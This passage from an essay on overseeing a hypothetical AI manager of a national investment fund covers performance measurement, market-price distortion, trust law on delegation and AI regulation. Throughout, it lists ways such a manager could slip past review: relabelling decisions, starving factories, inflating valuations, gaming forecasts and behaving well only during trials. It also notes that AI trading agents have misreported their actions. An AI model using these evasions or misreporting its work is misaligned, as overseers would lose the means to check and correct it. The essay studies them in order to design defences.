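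A size limit also determines how much work people have to do. The invented fund has 300 billion of new capital to invest each year, so it can make at most 300 investments above 1 billion, or a little over one per working day, which a committee might manage. With a threshold of 100 million there could be 3,000, about 12 a day, and the committee would probably start approving them without much thought. A higher threshold leaves more decisions to the machine, and the manager would have a reason to keep projects just below it.

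The list of reserved decisions is easiest to evade if the AI manager labels its own decisions. It could describe a factory closure as a restructuring and avoid review. The checking program should therefore use facts from other sources, such as the number of jobs a company reports to the tax office. But a manager could still withhold investment from a factory for years until it closed, without anyone deciding to close it. No check on single decisions would catch that, so people would need to review how the manager has treated each company over several years.

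A program also needs a rule for when market moves push the fund past a limit without any trading. If markets become twice as volatile, an expected tracking error of 0.7 percentage points can rise to 1.4 overnight. The bank's rules then require the chief executive to notify the board and work out an appropriate and cost-effective way to return within the limits, but they do not require an immediate sale. A program that sold automatically whenever the fund exceeded a limit could repeat what happened in August 2007, when funds cut their positions at the same time and pushed prices further against themselves. It would be safer for the program to block orders that worsen the breach, allow those that reduce it, and let people decide how quickly to sell.

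## Judging results when the fund is most of the market

Once a legislature has set the objective and the limits, it has to judge the manager's performance. Norway compares its fund's return with a benchmark's. This works because the fund owns only about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, so other investors determine what the benchmark earns. If a fund owned most of its home market, a benchmark for that market would mostly reflect the fund's own holdings, and the comparison would reveal little about how well the fund was managed.

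### The arithmetic of a dominant owner

In 1991 the economist William Sharpe used simple arithmetic to show that investors as a group cannot beat the market. He called an investor passive if she holds every share in the same proportions as the market. If the market returns 8 percent, passive investors earn 8 percent before costs. Active investors, meaning everyone else, must also average 8 percent before costs, because the two groups together own the whole market. Active investors spend more on research and trading, so their average return after costs is lower than that of passive investors. Some of them can still beat the market, but only if others do worse than the market.

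The same addition shows what happens when one investor becomes very large. Let s be the fund's share of the market at the start of the year, F its return, and O the return of all other owners. The market's return M is the weighted average of the two:

M = sF + (1 − s)O.

The fund's lead over the market is therefore

F − M = (1 − s)(F − O).

Norway's fund owns so little of the world's markets that its lead over the market is almost the same as its lead over other investors. The invented fund owns 80 percent of its market. If it earns 9 percent and private owners earn 4 percent, the market returns 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8 percent. The fund then leads the market by only 1 point, although it beat the private owners by 5. If it owned the whole market, its lead would be zero however well or badly it did.

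An overseer who knows the formula can multiply the lead by five. Tracking error shrinks in the same proportion as the lead, so this shrinking alone does not make skill harder to tell from luck. But it does make a risk limit copied from another fund much looser. If the invented fund adopted Norway's tracking-error limit of 1.25 points, the difference between its return and the private owners' could have a standard deviation of 6.25 points.

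Sharpe's addition assumes that the set of shares stays the same. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, points out that companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and join or leave indexes, so even passive investors have to trade, often at worse prices than active ones. Newly listed companies typically sell their shares for 10 to 20 percent less than the price at which trading begins. Pedersen is a principal at AQR, which sells active management, but his point is sound and applies to the most important part of the invented fund's work. If the fund pays founders 8 billion for a start-up worth 10 billion, it gains 2 billion without any other shareholder losing. An index that adds the start-up only after it lists would miss that gain, or the loss if the fund had overpaid.

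### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

The information ratio is a manager's average active return divided by its tracking error. A manager who beats the benchmark by an average of 0.3 points a year, with a tracking error of 1 point, has a ratio of 0.3. Dividing the average by the typical effect of luck over T years, which is the tracking error divided by √T, gives the t-statistic:

t = information ratio × √T.

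A manager with no skill would reach the usual t-statistic threshold of 2 only about once in 44 tries. A manager whose average yearly excess return is 0.3 times its standard deviation would take (2/0.3)² years, or about 44, to reach it. Measuring returns monthly instead of yearly does not help, because each month's result is noisier relative to the average.

Even after 44 years, the manager has only a 50% chance of passing the test, because its record could turn out better or worse than its true skill warrants.

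| True information ratio | Years until the expected t-statistic is 2 | Years for an 80 percent chance of reaching 2 | Chance of trailing the benchmark after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 807 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 13% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 1% |

Suppose a parliament thinks it equally likely that its AI manager has a ratio of 0.3 or no skill. After five years, the manager is ahead of the benchmark. A skilled manager would be ahead 75 percent of the time and an unskilled one 50 percent, so the chance that this one is skilled rises from 50 percent to 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 60 percent. If the parliament dismissed every manager that was behind after five years, it would lose a quarter of the skilled ones and keep half of the unskilled ones.

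No AI model would stay in use for 44 years. If the fund replaced its model every year, it would have one year of results from each of 44 managers, and the combined record would mainly be evidence of how well the fund's staff choose models. Returns can still reveal a very bad manager in reasonable time, since a ratio of −1 takes about four years to detect. A sudden loss of several times the normal tracking error needs investigation at once, regardless of the estimate of average skill.

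### The 2009 evaluation in Norway

Norway had its own manager tested in this way after heavy losses in 2008. In August 2009 the government appointed three finance professors to examine Norges Bank's active management (Ministry of Finance, *A broad evaluation of active management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund*, 2009). Their report, *Evaluation of Active Management of the Norwegian Government Pension Fund* (Ang, Goetzmann and Schaefer), covered monthly returns from January 1998 to September 2009.

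The average active return was 0.02 percent a month. If the true average had been zero, luck would have produced a result at least that far from zero more than half the time. Up to the end of 2007, after ten good years, the average had been 0.03 percent and statistically significant. Less than two bad years were enough to make it insignificant. The fund's active risk was about 0.25 percent a month, which implies an annual information ratio of roughly 0.3, the same as in the example above.

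Ang and colleagues then asked where the active returns had come from. They chose ten factors, or well-known sources of return, such as the difference in returns between small and large companies or between safe and risky bonds. They used a regression to estimate how strongly the fund's active return moved with each factor. If the active return tended to rise by 0.1 points whenever small companies beat large ones by 1 point, the fund had in effect bet on small companies. Anyone can make that bet by following a simple rule, without studying individual companies.

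Exposure to the factors explained about 70 percent of the active returns. It also explained much of the crisis losses, which came mainly from bets on liquidity and volatility. Such bets have the same pattern of returns as selling insurance against a crash. The professors estimated the fund's exposures from data available before the worst months, combined them with the factors' later returns, and got losses broadly similar to the real ones. Because the exposures came from earlier data, overfitting is less likely to explain the match.

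The professors thought that these risks suited a patient investor but that the fund's owner should choose them deliberately. They recommended building the factors into the benchmark, so the manager would get credit only for what it added beyond them. If an AI manager made similar bets, a factor regression would be one of the few tests that could reveal them before a crisis.

Norway kept the idea of regular outside scrutiny. By 2014 it was reviewing the fund every four years and had brought Ang back for the next review (Chazen Global Insights, 2014). It did not adopt the factor benchmark, and *A Review of Norges Bank's Active Management of the Government Pension Fund* (Dahlquist and Ødegaard, 2018) still described the fund as a "mega index fund".

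### When the fund sets the prices

All of these tests rely on prices that other investors set. Norway can mostly assume this, since its fund is "more of a price-taker than price-maker", as former IMF director Otaviano Canuto told Observer. The invented fund would mostly set prices itself.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why prices can't reflect everything that research could find. Research costs money, and if prices already reflected all its findings, nobody could profit from doing it. People would stop, and prices would become less accurate. Prices therefore have to stay wrong by just enough to reward the people who study companies.

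Overseers need market prices to judge a manager's decisions afterwards, even if planners don't need them to make the decisions. Suppose private investors, whose research helps set those prices, spend 0.5 percent of their holdings on research each year. If they owned all 12.5 trillion of the country's business capital, they would spend 62.5 billion. If they owned only 2.5 trillion, they would spend 12.5 billion studying the same companies. The fund could make up the difference, and AI might do the work cheaply. But prices would then largely reflect the manager's own opinions, so an overseer could not use them to check those opinions.

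Many of the fund's companies would have no market price, so someone would have to estimate their value. A common method divides next year's payout by the required return minus expected growth. If a company will pay out 5 billion next year, investors require a 6 percent return, and the payout should grow by 1 percent a year, the company is worth 5/(0.06 − 0.01), or 100 billion. Raising the growth forecast to 1.5 percent raises the value to 111 billion. An AI manager that supplied the forecasts could report an 11 percent gain even though nothing had changed at the company.

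The Bank of Japan provides the best evidence of how a very large domestic buyer affects prices. In December 2010 it began buying exchange-traded funds, which hold all the shares in an index, to support the economy. By March 2021 it held 51.5 trillion yen of them, more than 7 percent of the main section of the Tokyo stock exchange, according to *The Bank of Japan's Stock Holdings and Long-term Returns* (Ichiue, 2024).

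The effect of such purchases is hard to measure because the bank bought when shares were falling. The bank had an unwritten rule of buying when the index had fallen past a certain point by midday. *The Impact of Central Bank Stock Purchases* (Fukui and Yagasaki, 2026) compares days just past that point with days just short of it, which should otherwise have been much alike. From late 2016, when the bank also held long-term interest rates near zero, a typical purchase of 0.01 percent of the market's value raised share prices by 0.2 to 0.4 percent over the following days. Before then, the paper finds no clear effect on share prices, though interest rates rose.

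Ichiue studied the longer run using the bank's purchases of funds that track the Nikkei 225. The index gives more weight to companies with high share prices, so the bank ended up with unusually large stakes in some companies for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For each extra percentage point of a company that the bank held, the company's shares returned roughly 6 to 9 percentage points more between 2010 and 2021. The extra return did not reverse in the nine months after the bank stopped buying Nikkei funds. Studies of American shares typically find an effect of about 1 point.

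Even the American figure would be a problem for the invented fund. Suppose the fund owns 80 billion of a company worth 100 billion and buys another 1 billion from private owners. If the price rises by 1 percent, as in the United States, its existing stake gains 0.8 billion on paper. If the price rises by 8 percent, as in Japan, the stake gains 6.4 billion. A manager judged on returns could inflate them this way at thousands of companies, and an auditor would find that the reported prices matched the market.

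Prices in Japan also seem to have become less informative. *The Bank of Japan's equity purchases and stock illiquidity* (El Kalak, Leung and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,083 companies and found that when the bank owned more of a company, its shares were harder to trade, their prices reacted more slowly to news, and their returns were less informative about future earnings. Adjusting for risk does not solve the problem, because the bank's purchases also made shares look safer. Katagiri, Shino and Takahashi found that buying when the market was falling reduced the shares' measured sensitivity to the market.

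AlphaGalileo's *Shedding Light on the Impact of the Bank of Japan's Exchange-Traded Fund* reported that the bank's purchases also increased the supply of shares that traders could borrow and sell short, which weakened the effect on prices. And the bank bought whole indexes without studying companies, whereas a well-informed manager might make some prices more accurate. The Japanese numbers therefore cannot simply be scaled up to a fund that owns 80 percent of the market. But prices in Japan moved a lot even though others still owned more than 90 percent of the market.

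A price that depends on the owner not selling is also a poor guide to what the owner could get by selling. By the end of September 2026, the Bank of Japan had a paper profit of 76.2 trillion yen on its ETFs, according to Jiji Press' *Unrealized Profit on BOJ-Held ETFs Hits Record High*. The bank began selling in January 2026 and says the market has absorbed the sales well, according to Toyo Keizai's *日銀ETFの巨額売却益で将来の日本財政をサポート*. But CNA's *BOJ sets ETF sale pace at 860 billion yen a year* reports that selling everything will take about 43 years, even at the faster pace planned from 2027.

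### Measures that depend less on share prices

The return on physical capital is a company's operating profit divided by the cost of replacing its buildings, machines and software. Share prices do not affect it. Suppose the fund's companies make 600 billion a year on assets that would cost 10 trillion to replace, a return of 6 percent. If the manager invests another 300 billion and yearly profit rises by 12 billion, the new money earns only 4 percent. That figure is a better measure of the manager's recent choices than the average return. Ang and colleagues similarly suggested measuring cash flow alongside returns for Norway's slow-maturing investments.

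A manager can raise this measure by charging monopoly prices, putting off maintenance, or writing off old plants. If it wrote off plants valued at 1 trillion and profit stayed the same, the return would rise from 6 to 6.7 percent. Overseers would need an outside estimate of replacement cost and a rule that no write-off could improve the manager's score.

Productivity comes closer to what a country wants from new capital. Productivity growth is the part of a company's growth in output that extra workers and equipment do not explain. If output grows by 4 percent, equipment by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, and equipment accounts for 40 percent of costs and labour for the rest, productivity grows by 4 − 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 percent. The statistician must count goods or correct for price changes. Otherwise, a monopolist's price rise will look like higher output.

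A manager can most easily score well on productivity by funding companies that were already improving. An overseer could use Fukui and Yagasaki's method to compare companies that scored just above the manager's funding cutoff with those just below it. The comparison fails if the manager can raise the scores of companies it prefers so that they qualify, so the manager should record each score before it knows what the cutoff will be.

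Foreign comparisons use prices and costs that the fund does not control. If output per worker grows 2 percent a year at the country's steelmakers and 3 percent at similar foreign ones, the manager should explain the gap. It may have causes other than poor management, such as older mines or more expensive energy. Whoever chooses the comparison countries can largely determine the result, so the legislature should name them in advance. Foreign comparisons would also become less useful if other countries used the same AI model, because its mistakes would affect both sets of results.

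Random assignment gives the clearest evidence about cause. Fukui and Yagasaki remark that "No hedge fund randomizes when trading financial assets", but a public fund could draw lots to decide which projects go to the AI manager and which to a human committee or a fixed rule, and then compare the profits. If project returns have a standard deviation of 20 points a year, and each side gets 200 projects, luck will typically move the difference between the averages by 20 × √(2/200), or 2 points. The gap would have to reach about 4 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. With 1,000 projects on each side, 1.8 points would be enough.

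These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently. If the AI manager put the same technology into all 1,000 of its projects, the trial would mostly test that technology. The two sides can also affect each other. Suppose the AI manager's companies gain 3 billion by taking customers from the committee's companies, which lose 3 billion. The AI manager appears to be ahead by 6 billion, but the country has gained nothing. Assigning whole regions or industries to each side reduces this interference, but leaves far fewer units to compare. Keeping a small random trial running permanently would also be wise, because a manager could behave well during a trial and differently once it ends.

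Scoring the manager's own forecasts gives results soonest. Before each large investment, the manager states the probability that, for example, a factory will reach its planned output within a year. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80 percent costs 0.04 if the factory succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. If the manager believes the probability is p but states q, its expected penalty is

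(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. A manager that wants a good score therefore does best by stating what it believes.

The manager can also make many forecasts. If it gave each of 1,000 independent events an 80 percent chance, about 800 should happen, and luck would typically move the count by about 13. If only 750 happened, an overseer would know within a year or so that the manager was overconfident. The manager would have to file each forecast with someone else in advance, especially since AI trading agents have often misreported what they did.

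A manager that chooses its own forecasting questions can pick easy ones, so the overseer should set the questions and also put them to outside forecasters. A more serious problem is that the manager controls most of the companies it makes forecasts about. If it predicts that a factory will fail, it can make the prediction come true by withholding investment, so some questions should concern things it cannot influence, such as foreign demand, or companies it rejected that private investors then funded. By Goodhart's law, forecast accuracy also becomes a less reliable measure once the manager's job depends on it. Accurate forecasts do not show that the manager wants the right outcome, since it could predict exactly how much a merger would raise prices and approve the merger for that reason.

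## Legal limits on giving a trustee's decisions to a machine

A board would need legal authority to appoint an AI manager, even if it could measure the manager's results. Much of the relevant law comes from trusts, in which a trustee holds property for the benefit of others. For much of the twentieth century, an American trustee could not normally let anyone else choose the trust's investments.

### From a ban to a set of conditions

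Under the old rule, a trustee could give routine tasks to other people but had to make discretionary decisions personally. The *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* (1959), an influential summary of American trust law, treated the choice of investments as plainly discretionary. Langbein (1994), in *Reversing the Nondelegation Rule of Trust-Investment Law*, finds one good reason for the rule. A trustee needs a court's permission to resign, so that the handover is orderly and the accounts are usually checked. A trustee who delegated everything could in effect resign and install a successor without these safeguards.

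The rule against delegation mostly encouraged pretence in investment matters. Trustees could take advice as long as they formed their own judgment, so those with no investment skill hired an adviser and formally decided to follow each recommendation. Langbein argues that a trustee who does this routinely has in fact delegated the choice. The same reasoning would apply to a board that always follows its AI system's advice.

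American lawmakers dropped the rule against delegation in stages. Congress did so for pension funds in 1974, in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). A new edition of the Restatement reversed the rule in 1992, and Langbein then helped draft the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law for the states. By 2023 about 45 states, counting Washington, D.C., had adopted the act, according to Greenleaf Trust's *Trustee's Duty to Delegate* (2023). Under the new Restatement, a trustee may have a duty to delegate if a prudent investor would.

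Under the part of the old rule that survives, a trustee cannot hand over the whole trust. Giving an AI manager full discretion over the portfolio might be allowed, but letting it also set the objective, decide the payouts and review its own work would break the rule.

### What a trustee must do when hiring an agent

Section 9 of the Uniform Prudent Investor Act requires a trustee to use reasonable care, skill and caution in choosing the agent, setting the terms and periodically reviewing the agent's actions. A trustee who does all this is not liable for the agent's decisions. The agent owes the trust a duty to take reasonable care to follow the terms, and accepts the authority of the state's courts by taking the job. The official comment accompanying Colorado Revised Statutes' *Delegation of investment and management functions* adds that a trustee could not prudently sign a contract that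 left the trust with no claim against a reckless manager.

The UK's *Trustee Act 2000* and ERISA have a similar structure but differ in detail.

| | Uniform Prudent Investor Act | Trustee Act 2000 | ERISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may manage the investments | An agent chosen with care | Any person except a beneficiary | A bank, insurer or registered investment adviser that accepts fiduciary duties in writing |
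| Terms | Consistent with the trust's purposes | A written agreement, and a policy statement that the agent promises to follow | The pension plan must permit the delegation |
| Review | Periodic | Continuing, with a duty to step in when necessary | Continuing |
| When the trustee is liable for the agent's mistakes | After careless selection, terms or review | After careless appointment or review | After careless selection or monitoring |

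Two of the British restrictions would matter a great deal to a national capital fund. Trustees of a private trust may not delegate decisions about whether or how to distribute its assets, which in a national fund would include the payout to citizens. They also need a good reason to let an agent appoint a substitute, limit its liability or act with a conflict of interest. Software suppliers often want to limit their liability, and a supplier that can replace its model without asking the trustees has something close to a power to appoint a substitute.

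Other parts of the act fit a national fund badly. The act bans trustees from hiring beneficiaries, so no citizen could be hired to manage a fund that belongs to all citizens, although a company could. Pension trustees cannot use the act to delegate investment decisions, because separate legislation covers them.

### An agent that nobody can appoint

These statutes assume an agent who can sign a contract, owe duties and appear in court. A company can do all three because the law treats it as a person, but a computer program cannot. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges that studies how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on harm caused by AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the position that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies.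 The statement is not law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the group's earlier statements.

Today's AI is therefore a tool, and whoever uses it is responsible for what it does. A trustee who consults a spreadsheet still makes the decision, so they have not delegated anything and need no written agreement. But if an AI system picks the investments and the trustees merely let it, a court would probably conclude either that they decided carelessly or that they never exercised their judgment at all.

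Trustees who run the system themselves also lose the protection that comes with hiring an agent. Suppose a trust loses 100 million on a bad investment. If its trustees had carefully chosen and supervised an investment company, they would owe nothing, and the trust could sue the company for any carelessness. If they had used their own AI system, they would have to defend the investment as their own decision and might have to repay the loss personally.

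The safest course under present law is to hire a company that operates the AI and accepts responsibility for it. The fund should not count on also recovering money from the model's developer. According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm that they could not foresee.

For the invented fund, even a clear right to sue would be worth little. Few companies could pay for an error that cost the fund even 1 percent of its value. If the operating company were domestic, the fund would probably own 80 percent of it. If a court then ordered the company to pay the fund 10 billion in damages, the fund's stake would lose about 8 billion in value, so the fund would gain only about 2 billion, at the expense of the company's private owners. Liability would also deter the company less than it would if the two had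 separate finances, because the fund, as majority owner, would bear most of the damages.

Some legal systems divide the risk differently. Dentons, another law firm, discusses a rule in Quebec's civil code that makes the custodian of a thing liable for injury the thing causes on its own, unless the custodian proves that it was not at fault. If a court applied this rule to an AI manager, the injured party would not need to work out what had gone wrong inside the system.

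Trustees may also face claims for refusing to use AI. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* reports that the taskforce's statement covers possible negligence in not using it. This matches the newer American view that failing to delegate can be imprudent. If AI managers one day had clearly better records than human managers, a board that insisted on making every decision itself might have to justify that choice in court.

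### Care in choosing a manager whose reasoning is hidden

Courts judge trustees by how they acted at the time, so a bad investment outcome does not by itself prove a breach. The law also does not require trustees to understand each of an agent's decisions. A retired teacher on a pension board, for example, could not reproduce a bond trader's analysis. She relies on indirect evidence, such as the trader's record, qualifications and reputation, and much of this evidence is missing for an AI model.

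The Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Prudent Investor Act* (2019) lists what a trustee should look into before hiring an investment agent, including experience, past performance, professional licences and insurance against professional mistakes. Trustees could check all of these for the company that operates an AI manager, but the model itself has no licence and, because suppliers replace their models so often, hardly any track record. Trustees should therefore treat a major change of model as a new appointment and test the replacement before it takes over.

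They would have to base most of their judgment on tests. They could give the model invented applications for capital, some with a hidden flaw, and count how many flaws it found. They could also submit the same application twice, changing only a fact that should not matter, such as the town where the factory stands. Independent specialists should design the cases, since a supplier that had seen them could train the model on them.

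The terms have to be precise enough for someone to notice a breach. Under the *Trustee Act 2000*, trustees must write a policy statement, check whether the agent follows it, and revise it when circumstances require. They must also consider using any power they have to direct or dismiss the agent, and use it when they think it necessary. An instruction to "act in citizens' best interests" would give them almost nothing to check, unlike a definite rule such as "Do not approve a merger if the combined company would sell more than 40 percent of a product."

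Sampling could make the review manageable. If the AI manager takes 2,000 decisions a year, experts could examine 100 of them at random. If 3 percent of all decisions broke the policy, the chance of finding no breach in the sample would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the manager breaks the policy less than 3 percent of the time. But 3 percent of 2,000 is 60 decisions, and one of them might close a country's largest steelworks, so trustees would need to review the largest decisions individually.

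All this assumes that the experts can recognise a breach. If nobody can design a test that separates good decisions of a certain kind from bad ones, a prudent trustee should probably not delegate those decisions to a machine.

### Lawsuits over automated trading

The best-known lawsuit over an AI manager concerns K1, a system that read news and social media, predicted investors' mood and sent orders for US stock futures to a broker. Samathur Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong investor, heard about K1 from a fund salesman in 2017. He let it manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own cash and the rest from Citigroup, according to Financial Advisor's *Who to Take to Court When a Robot Loses Your Fortune*. On 14 February 2018 it lost about $20 million, or 8 percent of Li's cash. Li's lawyers blamed an automatic sell order and said that a system as sophisticated as the one he had been promised would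 not have triggered it.

The investment manager, Tyndaris, sued Li's company, MMWWVWM, for about $3 million in unpaid fees. The company counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), which draws on the court filings, lists among the issues in dispute how thoroughly Tyndaris had tested K1, whether it had used the system as a prudent professional would, and how much human intervention was appropriate. The client had wanted no human intervention, to remove emotion and bias.

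The parties reportedly settled before trial, so the court never ruled on human intervention. A ruling would have helped anyone considering an AI manager, but the judgment might have rested on what the salesman had promised instead. The case left the law roughly where it was, though it showed why boards should keep records of a system's tests and of what the supplier said about them. Simmons & Simmons thought a court was unlikely to accept the defence that the computer had acted independently.

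Singapore's courts have decided a case involving much simpler software. In April 2017 a fault on the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led B2C2's trading program to sell ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake, so the court had to decide whether B2C2 had known about it. The trial judge ruled that because the program was "largely deterministic", the court should consider the programmer's state of mind when he wrote it. The programmer had not known of any mistake, and Quoine lost. Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the Court of Appeal upheld the result.

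This reasoning is hard to apply to a system that learns. The engineers who trained a language model had no view about the price of a particular factory, so a court that examined their state of mind would find nothing relevant. It would have to ask what the system's operator knew, or should have known, when the deal went through.

A fund that cannot explain how its AI manager makes decisions might also be unable to recover money lost to fraud. Suppose a company lies to the AI manager and receives 5 billion of new capital. To win a claim for deceit, the fund would have to prove that the lie influenced the decision to invest. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, a comment on a fraud case brought by Denmark's tax authority, argues that businesses will need to explain how their system is designed and how that design shows that the system relied on the false statement.

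### Whether a machine could be a fiduciary

Lawrence Solum, an American legal scholar, asked in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) whether an AI could serve as a trustee. He imagined a program that at first only advises a human trustee. Later the trustee nearly always follows its advice, and eventually someone sets up a trust with no human trustee, to save fees and remove the temptation to steal. One objection is that an AI could not pay for its mistakes, but Solum replied that it could be insured. Another is that it might lack the judgment to handle events the trust's founder had not foreseen, but a human could take over in those cases.

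The case against AI fiduciaries is strongest if loyalty depends on motive. Lionel Smith argued in *The Motive, Not the Deed* (2003) that a loyal fiduciary must do the right things for the right reasons. Although he was not writing about AI, on this view a system with no motives could never be loyal, however well it behaved. But courts can only infer a human trustee's motives from conduct and documents, and they might do the same for a machine. After a large loss, citizens would also probably care more about who was responsible than about the manager's motives.

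Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant oppose legal personality for AI in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), partly because people could use it to avoid liability. A supplier could set up a risky AI manager as a separate legal person with almost no assets, collect the fees and leave the fund with nobody to sue who could pay. Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that American law might already permit something similar. A founder could set up a company whose rules require it to follow a program, then leave it with no human members.

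Other scholars want developers to design AI systems to meet fiduciary standards. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes that AI advisers put the user's interests first, disclose conflicts of interest or refuse to advise, and protect private information. Feng and colleagues make fiduciary duty the first of their five principles for AI financial planners. Erickson answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer by pointing out that a hammer does not present itself as a trusted adviser. His argument works best for a chatbot with one user. An AI managing a national fund would serve millions of people whose interests conflict, such as a factory's workers and its customers, and it might never speak to any of them.

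Erickson accepts that the legal duty could rest on the companies that build and operate the system. This leads to a third position, that a licensed company should stand between the fund and the AI. ERISA already requires a pension fund's investment manager to be a regulated firm if the trustees want protection from liability for its decisions. Kurz and colleagues note that EU rules likewise leave an investment firm responsible for checking that its advice suits the client, even when software does the checking. Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson go further for company boards, proposing in *Boards-R-Us* (2014) that firms be allowed to serve as directors.

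This arrangement fits existing law best, and design standards could be a condition of the licence. But a licence alone would not prevent the company from being a shell, so the legislature would need to require it to hold enough capital to cover ordinary mistakes and to employ staff with the skill and authority to overrule the system. No company could cover the invented fund's largest losses, so the state would still have to bear those.

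### Funds that rest on statute

Most sovereign wealth funds are created by statute, and trust law applies to them only where the legislature has adopted parts of it. Alaska state law, for example, requires the state's fund to follow a prudent-investor rule. Norway's Government Pension Fund Act gives the fund no legal rights or obligations of its own and rules out lawsuits against it. Norwegians own the fund in the political sense, but they cannot sue its manager as the beneficiaries of a private trust could.

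In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for the state fund's yearly payout to residents, and state senator Bill Wielechowski sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against him in *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), holding that the payout depended on a yearly vote of the legislature and was subject to the governor's veto. A country that wanted its citizens to be able to challenge an AI manager in court would have to write that right into the fund's law.

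Public bodies generally have only the powers that the law gives them, and a body to which parliament gives discretion usually cannot delegate it without permission. Some countries therefore expressly authorise automated decisions. In Australia, the Social Security (Administration) Act lets the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the department head's own. Germany has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017, but only where a law authorises them and the official would have had no discretion. Choosing which ventures get capital is almost entirely discretionary. The German rule covers formal decisions about individuals and probably would not apply to a share purchase, but it indicates how cautious a legislature might be.

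*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian case, shows what can happen without such authority. A tax official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter agreeing to accept about A$839,000, described as including interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later said that it had never decided to waive the rest of the interest, more than A$300,000. Two of the three appeal judges agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act, and that the official had not gone through that mental process. The third judge, Duncan Kerr, objected that the legal concept of a decision had to adapt to automation.

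The same reasoning could cause trouble for a national fund. Suppose its AI manager writes to a company promising 2 billion for a new factory, and the company starts building. The fund could later argue that no person decided to invest, so there was no decision to enforce. A company that the system refused could struggle to challenge the refusal, since courts often need a decision before they can review one. Contract law might help the first company but not the second, which would have no contract.

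American courts also limit how far the government can hand its powers to private parties. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to rely on a private company's calculations when setting a charge on telephone carriers, because the company gave advice and the agency made the final decision. Opponents had complained that the agency rubber-stamped the figures. By the same logic, the commission in the Sanders bill could probably use AI recommendations if it kept real authority over them. It is less clear whether a court would accept a commission that approved thousands of decisions a day, or how it would treat a system the government ran itself.

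A legislature could settle much of this by naming the decisions that software may take and stating that each counts as a decision of the fund's board. Companies could then rely on promises made through the system and challenge its refusals. But the board would be legally responsible for thousands of decisions that no member had seen, and people with other options might refuse to serve on it. The law could protect members who had chosen and supervised the system carefully, as trust law does for trustees, but then no one would owe the citizens anything if a careful board's system made an expensive mistake.

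## Explanations and conflicts of interest

A board that is legally responsible for thousands of decisions its members never saw needs a way to find out why they were made. Financial regulators have begun to specify how well an investment firm must understand its own AI. They wrote these rules for firms with private clients, so a legislature that set up a national fund would have to write its own version.

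### What regulators ask of investment firms

The main European text, *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, explains how existing law applies to firms that use AI to serve retail investors. A firm's management is responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them, and it should have an "appropriate understanding" of how the firm uses AI. ESMA expects firms to test their systems, including under extreme market conditions, and to keep records of the data, the algorithms, the decision-making process and any later changes. Firms must also control the use of outside tools such as ChatGPT, even when staff use them without management's knowledge. ESMA warns that many AI systems are black boxes, which makes a failing strategy harder to fix, but it does not say how much understanding is enough.

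The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to go further. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required a firm to examine any technology, even a spreadsheet, that it used to guide investment decisions in its dealings with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralise its effect. The SEC (2023) argued that software could spread a conflict faster and to more people than before. A firm that could not identify the conflicts in a black-box model would probably have had to modify the model or stop using it, even if a supplier had built it and kept the code secret.

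The SEC withdrew this proposal in June 2025, in a notice also titled *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025). It withdrew 13 other proposals at the same time, including one on investment advisers that outsource services. American advisers still have a general duty to eliminate conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly.

Two international papers from 2025 discuss AI in finance, but neither is binding. *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*, from IOSCO, the global association of securities regulators, surveys uses and risks and leaves any recommendations for later. *Managing Explanations*, from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, is more useful here. It points out that rules on financial models tend to assume someone can explain the model, although the available methods of explanation can be inaccurate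 and unstable. It suggests that regulators could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the firm adds other safeguards.

The law had changed little by the autumn of 2026, at least in Switzerland, Germany and Austria, the three countries that Kurz and colleagues reviewed. Their paper cites 2022 ESMA guidance under which firms document and test their algorithms, control changes to them and approve them internally.

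### Explaining a decision with numbers

One method of explanation, feature attribution, divides a model's output among the facts that went into it. The usual formula comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to share out the gains from a joint project. If a model uses n facts, the share of fact i is

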